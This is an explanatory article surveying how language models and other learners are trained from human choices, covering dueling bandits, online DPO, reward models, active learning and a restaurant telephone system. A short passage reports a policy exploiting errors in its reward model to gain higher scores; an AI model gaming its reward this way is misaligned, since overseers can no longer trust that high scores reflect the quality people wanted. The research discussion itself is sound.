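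Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, use the term "committal behaviour" for a program becoming more likely to repeat whatever it does, regardless of how good it is. They gave a program two options, one better than the other, and shifted the rewards so that both were positive. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the program settled on the worse option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes bigger steps for rare options, and they proved a more reassuring result for the ordinary policy gradient. Still, live choices also give the chosen reply a positive reward, 1, and never give a negative one.

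Subtracting the average reward is a partial remedy. With five candidates, the chosen reply would then get 0.8 and each rejected one −0.2. If the program samples its candidates, this leaves the average update unchanged. It also stops the chosen reply from becoming more probable when all five candidates are identical.

But subtracting the average doesn't always preserve variety. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on maths problems using coin-flip rewards with the average subtracted. A simple approximation predicts that the models' variety will stay constant, but it fell. Chen and colleagues traced the fall to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far an update can change the probability of a word. So a training method can make a model more predictable even when the feedback contains no information.

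Users' tastes may also shift towards what the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this effect to Ferbach and colleagues' mathematics in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. When the model learned only from users' picks, any output with a large enough head start, both in the model and in users' tastes, eventually took over completely. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Mixing in enough outside data in every round led to a single outcome that didn't depend on the starting point. Their experiments used image generators and the small language model GPT-2, not conversations.

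Even users with strong, stable preferences can't pick a reply they never see. If the program samples five candidates, a reply with a probability of 1% appears on about 5% of lists, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears on about 0.5%. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes how a program can get stuck this way when it gets no reward unless it clears a threshold. Once successful actions become rare, most batches contain no reward, and the program stops learning how to recover. If a user always picks a reply, the program keeps updating, but when all the candidates are bad, the update just makes the best of them more likely.

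The program therefore has to keep exploring. Chung and colleagues proved that, in their setting, the program ends up favouring the best option if it tries every option often enough. There are far too many possible sentences for that to be practical. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reviews more encouraging theory. To guarantee a good result, batch DPO needs data that covers the whole range of possible replies, while online training needs only data about replies near the current policy. Some newer variants also favour replies on which the model has little data.

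Diverse beam search therefore seems more useful. With it, imitating the chosen reply no longer matches a policy gradient, but the user sees less probable replies and can choose them.

### Learning only from comparisons

A branch of mathematics studies learners that see which option won but never receive a score. It grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses a slot machine to play and sees its payout. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) replaced the payout with a comparison, in which the learner selects two options and finds out only which one a person prefers.

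They had search engines in mind. A user can't reliably give a page of results a precise score such as 5.6, but a search engine can mix two rankings together and see which one gets more clicks. Users also tend to click on whatever is near the top, so counting clicks on individual results would be misleading.

The chance that option $w$ beats option $w'$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon(w, w')$, so $\epsilon$ is zero when people have no preference between them. Yue and Joachims measured a learner's performance by its regret over $T$ rounds, where $w^*$ is the best option:

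$$\Delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\epsilon(w^*, w_t) + \epsilon(w^*, w'_t)\right]$$

If 70% of people would prefer the best option to the first option shown, and 60% would prefer it to the second, the round adds $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. A round that shows the best option in both positions adds nothing.

Their learner has a current setting, which is a list of $d$ numbers. In each round it takes a step in a random direction and compares the new setting with the current one. If the new setting wins, the learner moves a little in that direction, and otherwise it stays where it was. Over enough rounds, the expected regret stays within this limit, where $C$ is a constant:

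$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T] \le C\sqrt{d}\; T^{3/4}$$

Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero, though it may fall slowly. Halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of parameters quadruples the comparisons needed for the same guarantee. Yue and Joachims tested the method on real search data with 367 parameters and simulated users. For a language model with billions of parameters, the guarantee is useless in practice. It also assumes that quality has a single peak, which can't be assumed for a neural network.

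The theory gives more support to learning from comparisons. In simulations, the learner saw only the winner of each comparison, yet it did about as well as one that could see the exact percentage of people who would prefer each setting, and sometimes better.

Later work fits a chatbot more closely. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a fixed list of options instead of a continuous range of settings. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes a less strict measure called weak regret, which is zero whenever the best option is among those shown. This suits a list of candidate replies, since a user who finds a good one can ignore the bad ones. A simple method is to keep the latest winner and test it against new challengers. If one option beats every other, this method's total weak regret eventually stops growing.

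Sometimes no reply is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Suppose three users rank replies A, B and C in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), which covers lists of more than two options, therefore also considers the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of winning a comparison. A Borda winner always exists, although several options can tie, as they do here. A chatbot that learns from many people needs a rule like this for combining their preferences, and imitating each pick as it comes in leaves that rule unstated.

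### DPO with fresh replies

Developers usually apply DPO in batches, to comparisons that people made earlier between another model's replies. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it online instead. At each step, the current model sampled two replies, a chooser picked the better one, and the DPO loss changed the weights. This resembles the 2016 chatbot's loop, except that random sampling replaces beam search and the rejected reply also affects the update. But the chooser was another, larger language model, because Guo and colleagues considered human choosers far too expensive.

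When human raters compared summaries of forum posts, they preferred the online version in 64% of cases and batch DPO in 8%, and the rest were ties. On requests for help, the figures were 59% and 20%. The batch version began to get worse after about 3,500 training steps, while the online version kept improving. The online version's replies were longer, which raters often like, but they still scored higher than others of the same length.

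The fresh replies may not explain all of the online version's lead, because the batch version learned from stored human judgements and the online version from a large AI model's choices. When Guo and colleagues replaced the large chooser with a small one, the online version won only 36% of comparisons with batch DPO, according to an AI judge. Human raters scored the two about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Even with the small chooser, the online version still beat the model it had started from in 82% of comparisons. On requests for help, a larger model trained with the same small chooser beat batch DPO in 59% of comparisons. Online training therefore helped with either chooser, but its big lead over batch DPO on summaries depended on a good one.

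Guo and colleagues suggest that real users could replace the AI chooser, but their model's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons. No single user would make that many choices, though a service with many users could collect them quickly. The 2016 chatbot could change an answer after one pick, but only by taking large steps.

### People grade on a curve

All of these methods treat a person's judgement as information about the reply, but that judgement also depends on what the person expects from the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the last round,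 every dog took the same safe but slow route. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

For the same first step of that route, dogs that had been bad got an average of 9.8, dogs that had been alright got −18.3, and dogs that had been good got −10.8. The workers rewarded improvement and punished failure to improve. The responses varied a lot within each group, and only the difference between the bad dogs and the other two groups was statistically clear.

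A program that treats such feedback as a fixed reward can go wrong. Trainers often stop praising a behaviour once the learner has mastered it, and the program may conclude that the behaviour has lost its value and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues report an example of this with a robot. They propose treating feedback as an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does:

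$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. $Q^\pi$ is the long-run reward the learner can expect after that action, and $V^\pi$ is the average it can expect from its current policy. As the learner adopts a good action, the average rises and the advantage shrinks to zero, just as a trainer gradually stops praising a learned behavior. Their algorithm, COACH, replaces the reward in a policy gradient with the person's feedback. They showed that if the feedback matches the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including feedback that matches the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

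Picking from a list avoids part of the problem if the candidates are samples from the current policy, because the user is then comparing each reply with what the model usually produces. The effective reward $H(y)$ averages 1, so $H(y) - 1$ is positive for replies that win more often than the model's typical reply and negative for those that win less often. It behaves like an advantage without extra effort from the user. As the model improves, so do the replies that each candidate competes against. A reply picked in an old log only beat an older model's replies, and it might lose to the ones the model produces now.

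## How does this differ from learning a reward model?

The 2016 chatbot used each human choice once, to update its policy towards the chosen reply. After that, the preference existed only as a small change in the policy's weights. Developers of the most capable models usually store human choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the policy to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Nobody writes down what makes a reply good in either approach, but the two differ in where the preference is stored and how often developers can reuse each choice.

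### Turning choices into scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs to play video games and control simulated robots. That can take thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch and grade all of it. With COACH, the dog-training method from the same year, the program learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give feedback in the person's place most of the time.

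A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The reward model gives every clip a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a prediction of the person's choice. For two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the message $x$, it is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

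Here $r$ is the score, $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust its weights to reduce $-\log \sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$ over all the stored choices, where $y^+$ is the chosen reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. Suppose a user picks "Why not?" over "Aww". If both replies score 0, the loss is 0.69. Moving the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 lowers it to 0.31. DPO uses the same formula but computes the scores from the policy's probabilities.

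The program then practised using the reward model's scores as rewards, while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the researchers kept refitting the reward model. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program came close to its performance with the true reward after 700 comparisons. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

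The timing of the comparisons mattered. In some tests with simulated choices, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model afterwards. In Pong, the program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the goal, and there were no later ones to correct the reward model.

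### Weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to conversation. Paid workers chatted mostly with models of 52 billion weights. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. As with the 2016 chatbot, people made these choices during a conversation, but each choice affected only how that conversation continued until the next round of training, when the model's weights were updated.

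For about five weeks in the last phase of the project, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week. Each time, they added the new choices to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the workers the new policies to talk to.

The reward model let them get far more training out of each human choice. They trained the policy on 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model. No person had judged replies to those 369,000 prompts, but the reward model could still score them. Training by imitating picked replies can't use such prompts, because every update needs a reply that a person picked.

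Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer choices train a better policy than old ones. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons between replies from their earliest model. They trained another on the same number, split equally among comparisons from the earliest model, comparisons involving replies that a reward model had selected, and comparisons from the weekly models. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. Part of the gain may have come from the workers' judgement, which the researchers thought had probably improved during the project.

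A policy can also exploit errors in a reward model. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

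Weekly updates help with this because the new comparisons cover high-scoring replies that the old reward model had little data on. Those comparisons are also harder to predict. The final reward model matched the workers' choices in 74% of comparisons between the earliest model's replies, but only 67% of comparisons between replies from the weekly models.

Developers tend to collect a large batch of choices between updates instead of updating both models after every choice. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives the usual reason: updating a large language model takes a lot of compute.

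### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, shortened the interval to 64 choices. (Asghari, of Google DeepMind, is not the Asghar who worked on the 2016 chatbot.) Their policy was a 9-billion-weight Gemma language model that had learned by imitation but not yet from preferences. The 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and maths. For each prompt, the policy wrote several replies, and a chooser picked between two of them.

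A simulator made the choices. It was a reward model trained on real human choices and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. It scored both replies, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into each reply's probability of winning, and picked the winner at random with those probabilities.

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of using the choices:

- **Offline:** collect every choice on replies from the starting policy, fit a reward model, and then train the policy against it. This is batch training.
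- **Periodic:** do the same after every 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 choices. The latest policy writes the next replies, and both models start again from scratch on all the choices so far. This is close to the weekly routine of 2022.
- **Online:** after every batch of 64 choices, adjust the reward model slightly, then the policy, and carry on from there.
- **Information-directed:** train online, but show the chooser the two replies whose comparison should teach the reward model most.

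The two online methods change the policy by this rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)_\ell$$

The first part is a policy gradient. Its reward is the reward model's estimate $p$ of the chance that $y$ beats $y'$, minus one half, plus a small number $\epsilon$. The second part keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\bar\theta}$, a running average of the policy's recent versions. At each word $\ell$ of the reply, KL measures how far the policy's next-word probabilities are from those of $\pi_{\bar\theta}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

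The program applies the rule to each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the reward model gives reply A an 80% chance of beating reply B. Without $\epsilon$, A gets a reward of 0.3 and B gets −0.3. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, A would get 0.35 and B would get −0.25.

Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the policy improved for a while and then got much worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but both gave a worse policy than the nudge did. They don't explain why the nudge works. One likely reason is that pushing rejected replies down can destabilise training, and the nudge makes the upward pushes slightly stronger than the downward ones.

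The online method used a reward model to train the policy on four pairs of replies for each choice, though the chooser saw only one of those pairs. The policy wrote 16 replies to a prompt, and the chooser compared two picked at random. After updating the reward model, the program trained the policy on those two replies and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. It then had the policy write 16 replies to another prompt and trained it on two more pairs, which the reward model had ranked.

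Even for that one pair, the policy learned from the reward model's estimate rather than directly from the choice. Suppose the reward model gives a reply a 30% chance of winning, and the chooser picks it anyway. The reward model might raise its estimate to 32%. The policy's reward for that reply is then −0.18 plus the small nudge, so the update makes the chosen reply less probable, whereas imitation would have made it more probable. Using a reward model therefore protects the policy from slips and odd choices, but someone with unusual tastes has to outweigh all the earlier choices before the policy moves toward their preferences.

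For the information-directed method, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which added less than 5% to its size. Each network started from different random weights and learned from the same choices, so their predictions tend to differ most where there is little evidence from past choices. The program checked all 120 possible pairs of the 16 replies and showed the chooser the pair for which the networks' predictions varied most.

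One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would have given the reward model almost no information. Variance is a better basis for choosing pairs than difference in wording, which the 2016 chatbot's search favoured, because two replies can differ in every word and still mean the same thing.

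The simulator scored each method by comparing the trained policy's replies with the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results of offline training with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, which is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to the win rates of both methods:

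$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. According to these curves, the information-directed method with 1 million choices would match offline training with 1 billion. The experiments measured the tenfold reduction in choices, but this thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation. The experiments used at most 200,000 choices, and 1 billion is 5,000 times that number. Nobody has tested the offline curve anywhere near that range. The formula also assumes that either method would eventually win every comparison with enough choices.

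The prompts were also single requests. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations for future work, so their results provide little evidence about how choices late in a conversation should count.

### How fresh do the replies have to be?

The online method differed from the offline one in how often the policy changed and in whose replies the chooser compared. Other researchers have studied the value of new replies more closely. But "online" can be misleading in their papers, because a reward model trained on old human choices can score the policy's new replies.

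In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss and the same human choices. The best online result beat the best offline result on all four datasets, by a clear margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for harmlessness and general chat.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often the policy that writes the replies needs new weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and passed its updated weights to that policy after every step, every ten steps, or never. They also tried GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. A reward model ranked the replies to chat requests, and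 a program checked the maths answers.

The table gives the results on two tests of chat requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, and one maths test.

| Training | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, weights never passed on | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, every ten steps | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, every step | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, every step | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

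Training on replies from a recent version of the model made a large difference, especially for chat. Copying the trained weights to the model that generates replies every ten steps usually worked about as well as doing so every step. Arena-Hard looks like an exception, but the two scored within two points of each other under a different judge. Waiting 100 steps worked for maths but was too unstable for chat. A service that learns from its users could therefore probably store their choices briefly before updating, without losing much.

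DPO and the policy gradient method did about equally well, so the choice between them seems to matter less than how fresh the replies are. But Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model in all their chat training, so their results don't show whether a chatbot can be trained without one. Their policies also learned to write longer replies, which that reward model tended to favour.

### Does the reward model earn its place?

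Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, using direct updates instead. Their best version of this beat offline training, but they report that it wasn't competitive with their online method, which used a reward model. This is the most relevant evidence against direct updates, since both methods learned online from the same chooser.

The comparison would be stronger evidence if the researchers had named the direct methods they tried. DPO on newly collected preference pairs, imitation of the preferred response, and a plain policy gradient behave quite differently, and a reader can't tell which of them did worse in the comparison or how carefully the researchers tuned it.

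The simulator is a bigger worry. It chose between replies by scoring each one and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so there was a hidden score for a reward model to find. Real people's choices may not come from any single score. For example, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the formula isn't a reasonable assumption when the choices come from many people.

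The simulated choices may have given the reward model some advantage, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry formula too, so a Bradley–Terry chooser should suit it nearly as well. Asghari and colleagues also deliberately used a simulator much larger than the policy, so that its choices would be too complex for their own models to reproduce easily.

A more recent comparison has the same weakness, because a reward model made the choices in place of a person and also judged the results. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compared several methods using the same number of choices, up to 30,000, on models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Its own method, which trains the policy with DPO but adds an ensemble of reward models, beat plain online DPO by a wide margin. The ensemble selected which comparisons to request and provided the labels for prompts on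 which its members mostly agreed. So DPO can benefit from a reward model even when it doesn't strictly need one.

It is surprising that a reward model helps at all, because all its information about preferences comes from the same choices a direct update would use, and training it can lose some of that information but not add to it. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences and training works perfectly.

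In practice, Swamy and colleagues found a difference when they trained models to summarise forum posts using both methods. They used the same human choices, starting model and DPO loss for each. The first method applied DPO directly to the human choices. The second trained a reward model on those choices, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the second method's summaries better. The reward model could also be used to improve a policy that had already been trained directly on the same choices.

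They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the extra training data wasn't the reason. The explanation that held up is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a model can learn to recognise good summaries from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write them. The policy can then be trained using those judgements. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking out the best summaries as one the same size as the policy.

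The direct route in Swamy and colleagues' experiment learned from old replies by other models, whereas a live user judges the current policy's own replies. In one test closer to live use, GPT-4o picked winners among summaries written by the starting policy itself, and DPO learned from those picks. This time the direct route roughly matched the first round of training through a reward model. The reward model was still useful afterwards, because it could score the improved policy's summaries without any new picks.

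This suggests that when a person has just chosen between fresh replies, updating the policy directly on that choice may lose little compared with using a reward model. The reward model's advantage is that the policy can keep training between choices without anyone judging its replies, which matters most when human choices are scarce.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited choices, which approach should do better depends on which model is too limited for its job. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can't represent the best behaviour, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO, and training DPO on fresh replies may not close the gap. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as the reward-model route. If both are limited in the same way, online DPO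 can beat both the reward-model route and batch DPO.

With few choices, the reward model can have another advantage. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-word replies, in which people's preferences depend on only $k$ out of $d$ features. After $n$ choices, the errors in the estimated rewards shrink roughly like this:

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

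DPO does worse because it has to learn how each word affects everything the policy might write next, and that effect depends on more than a few features. If 200 out of 4,000 features matter, the first fraction is about 1,700 divided by $n$ and the second is 4,000 divided by $n$. Ignoring constants, the reward model would need fewer than half as many choices. But this assumes a fitting method too slow for large problems, and a faster one has a weaker guarantee. In experiments with a model of 774 million weights and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that the reward model's advantage appeared as the number of comparisons fell.

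### The case for direct updates

Direct updates are simpler than learning a reward model. The online method of Asghari and colleagues trains two models of about 9 billion weights side by side and writes 16 replies to every prompt, while the 2016 chatbot needed one model, five replies and one step. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly note that DPO needs less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two replies per prompt. A single model may also provide some of the benefits of a reward model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the difference in reward between two replies from the policy's probabilities, and uses this estimate to steer online DPO towards replies on which it has little data.

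Another advantage of training without a reward model is that the policy has no second model to exploit, but this gives only limited protection. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies trained directly on stored choices also improved at first, then got worse as they moved away from the starting model. A fixed set of choices also leaves some kinds of responses uncovered, and training can move a policy toward them.

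Live choices are safer in this respect, because a person sees the policy's new replies and can reject the bad ones, but only if they notice what is wrong. Bai and colleagues' workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and they would presumably have done so whether their choices trained a reward model or changed the policy directly.

The best argument for direct updates is probably that they can adapt quickly to one person. Most reward models learn from many people's choices and give every user the same scores. Bai and colleagues agreed with their workers on only about 63% of comparisons, so a single set of scores must often be wrong for somebody. A direct update moves the policy towards what the current user just picked, as happened with the cheerful and rude copies of the 2016 chatbot.

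None of the comparisons between the two approaches tested this. They used choices from a single simulator or from many people pooled together, and measured average quality after thousands of choices. A developer could also train a small reward model for each user. If a person's taste depends on only a few things, such as length and tone, Shi and colleagues' result suggests that this model might learn it from fewer choices than a direct update would need.

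## How does this differ from active learning?

Active learning is another way to need fewer human choices. A program selects the examples that people label, aiming for those whose labels should teach it the most. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the underlying hypothesis that a program will perform better with less training if it can choose its own training data. Asghar and colleagues' 2016 chatbot paper has "active learning" in its title, but the chatbot had little control over what it learned from.

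### Who picked the questions?

Settles illustrates the benefit of active learning with 400 artificial points from two overlapping groups. After training on 30 random points, a classifier put 70% of the remaining points in the right group. With 30 points that the program had selected, it got 90% right. In a test on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, a classifier trained on 30 labeled posts was 81% accurate with selection and 73% accurate without it.

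Both examples used uncertainty sampling, in which the program requests a label for the example whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Labels for clear cases add little, because the program would have classified those cases correctly anyway. Another rule is to train several models on the same labels and request a label for the example on which their predictions differ most. Asghari and colleagues used a recent version of this rule with 100 small networks.

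The program also needs a source of examples. It can pick them from a large pool, receive them one at a time and decide whether to ask about each, or generate its own.

The user wrote every message, so the 2016 chatbot had no pool of messages to select from. It also didn't decide when to ask the user for a choice. It listed five candidate replies at every turn, even if the user had already given the same answer to the same message several times, and only the user could skip a choice.

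The chatbot generated the candidates itself, which is a risky way to get examples. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang asked people to label handwritten characters that a neural network had generated. Many of the characters were hybrids that nobody could recognise. The chatbot failed in a similar way when it produced "I wish i could robot".

Asghar and colleagues also call their method "online" and "human-in-the-loop", and those terms fit better than "active learning". Active learning sometimes uses diversity too, because when a program asks several questions at once, the most informative ones may all be about the same thing. Settles reports that methods which spread the questions out mostly beat random selection, but those methods also estimate how informative each question is. The chatbot's search only penalised repeated words and did not estimate what the model had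 yet to learn.

### Asking only about doubtful calls

A telephone system from the same year is a much clearer case of active learning. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was trained to give callers information about restaurants in Cambridge, England. Its policy chose among 20 kinds of action, and templates turned each action into words. The reward was 20 points for a successful call, minus 1 point for each turn. It was hard to tell whether a call had succeeded, because only the caller knew what they wanted.

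Su and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate this. A neural network first compressed each call into a list of 64 numbers, $d$. A Gaussian process then compared the call with earlier calls that people had rated. This is a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and also measures how uncertain each prediction is. It calculated the similarity of two calls, $d$ and $d'$, like this:

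$$k(d, d') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|d - d'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The constants $p$ and $\ell$ come from fitting the model to the ratings, and similarity falls as the two lists of numbers get further apart. An extra term allows for careless ratings. From these similarities, the method works out a score for the new call, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and turns it into a probability of success:

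$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Suppose $\mu$ is 1.5. If the system has ratings for many similar calls and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the estimate is 91%. If the call is unlike most earlier ones and $\sigma^2$ is 4, the estimate drops to 75%.

The system asked the caller for a rating only when the estimate was between 15% and 85%, so it would have asked about the unusual call but not the familiar one. It started by asking every caller and narrowed to this range over the first 50 calls. The system updated the policy after every call, using the caller's rating as the reward if it had asked for one and the reward model's prediction if it hadn't. It also used each rating to update the reward model.

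Su and colleagues tested this with paid workers, who phoned the system with tasks such as finding an expensive English restaurant. They trained three copies of the system on 850 calls each. The copies used 454 ratings in total, or about 150 each, compared with the 850 each they would have needed if every call were rated.

The policies performed at least as well as a system that learned from every rating, despite using 82% fewer ratings. The two did not differ significantly from call 400 to call 500. Between calls 500 and 850, workers rated 90.9% of the policies' calls as successful, compared with 87.1% for the other system.

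Su and colleagues credit the better result to the reward model's allowance for careless ratings, and it probably doesn't come from asking users for fewer ratings. They didn't test the same reward model with a rating for every call.

The reward model also had a blind spot. On the calls it didn't ask about, it agreed with the callers about 95% of the time. But callers rated 90% of those calls as successful, so a program that always guessed "success" would have done almost as well. The reward model missed nearly half of the 204 failures, and the policy received the full reward for them. (The researchers could check this because the workers rated those calls too. The trial therefore measured how many ratings the system needed, and not how callers react to fewer questions.)

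The table compares active learning with live choices, as the 2016 chatbot used them, and with learning a reward model.

| | Live choice | Reward learning | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the query | The user writes the message, and the model offers the replies | Usually nobody: prompts come from users or a collection, and the policy samples replies | The program, by what it expects to learn |
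| What the system stores | Only the changed weights | The choices and a reward model | The labelled examples |
| When the model updates | After every choice | After a batch, from 64 choices to the whole collection | After each answer or batch of answers |
| What a person must do | Pick or write a reply at every turn | Compare pairs of replies | Answer only the questions the program selects |

The telephone system combined all three approaches by learning from live feedback, training a reward model on it, and selecting which calls to ask about.

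### Selecting questions for language models

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues selected both the prompts and the pairs of replies to be judged. In each round, a model with about 800 million weights wrote two replies to each of 2,000 to 4,000 prompts. The program sent 128 of these pairs to GPT-4, which picked the better reply in each. The program then retrained the model with DPO on all the picks so far.

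The program selected the pairs where the model's own preference was strongest. DPO uses the model's probabilities to score each reply, and the program measured the strength of the preference by the gap, $g$, between the two scores.

Picking large gaps is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, which would pick the smallest ones, but a DPO update is larger when the model's prediction was wrong. The update's weight is $\sigma(-g)$ if the judge agrees with the model and $\sigma(g)$ if the judge disagrees, where $g$ is the gap. For a gap of 3, these weights are 0.05 and 0.95, while a gap of 0 always gives 0.5.

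If the model's probabilities were accurate, the judge would disagree with the model on only 5% of pairs with a gap of 3, and the average weight of those pairs would be 0.09. The rule therefore makes sense only if the model is confidently wrong more often than its probabilities imply, which is likely early in training. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the selected pairs.

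On a task of completing film reviews, a model trained on 256 selected judgements beat its starting version 82% of the time, compared with 76% for one trained on 256 random judgements. With 768 judgements, the gap narrowed to two percentage points (90% against 88%). Muldrew and colleagues don't report how many judgements their method saves, but in their results for summaries, 384 selected judgements did slightly better than 512 random ones, which suggests a saving of about a quarter.

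*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) used the same gap in the opposite way, to decide whether to ask for a judgement. The program went through 62,000 stored pairs of replies. If the gap was below 1.5, which means the model gave its preferred reply less than an 82% chance of winning, the program looked up the stored judgement. Otherwise it trained on the model's own prediction. A model with 7 billion weights used 32,000 judgements this way and averaged 59.0 on six tests, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000.

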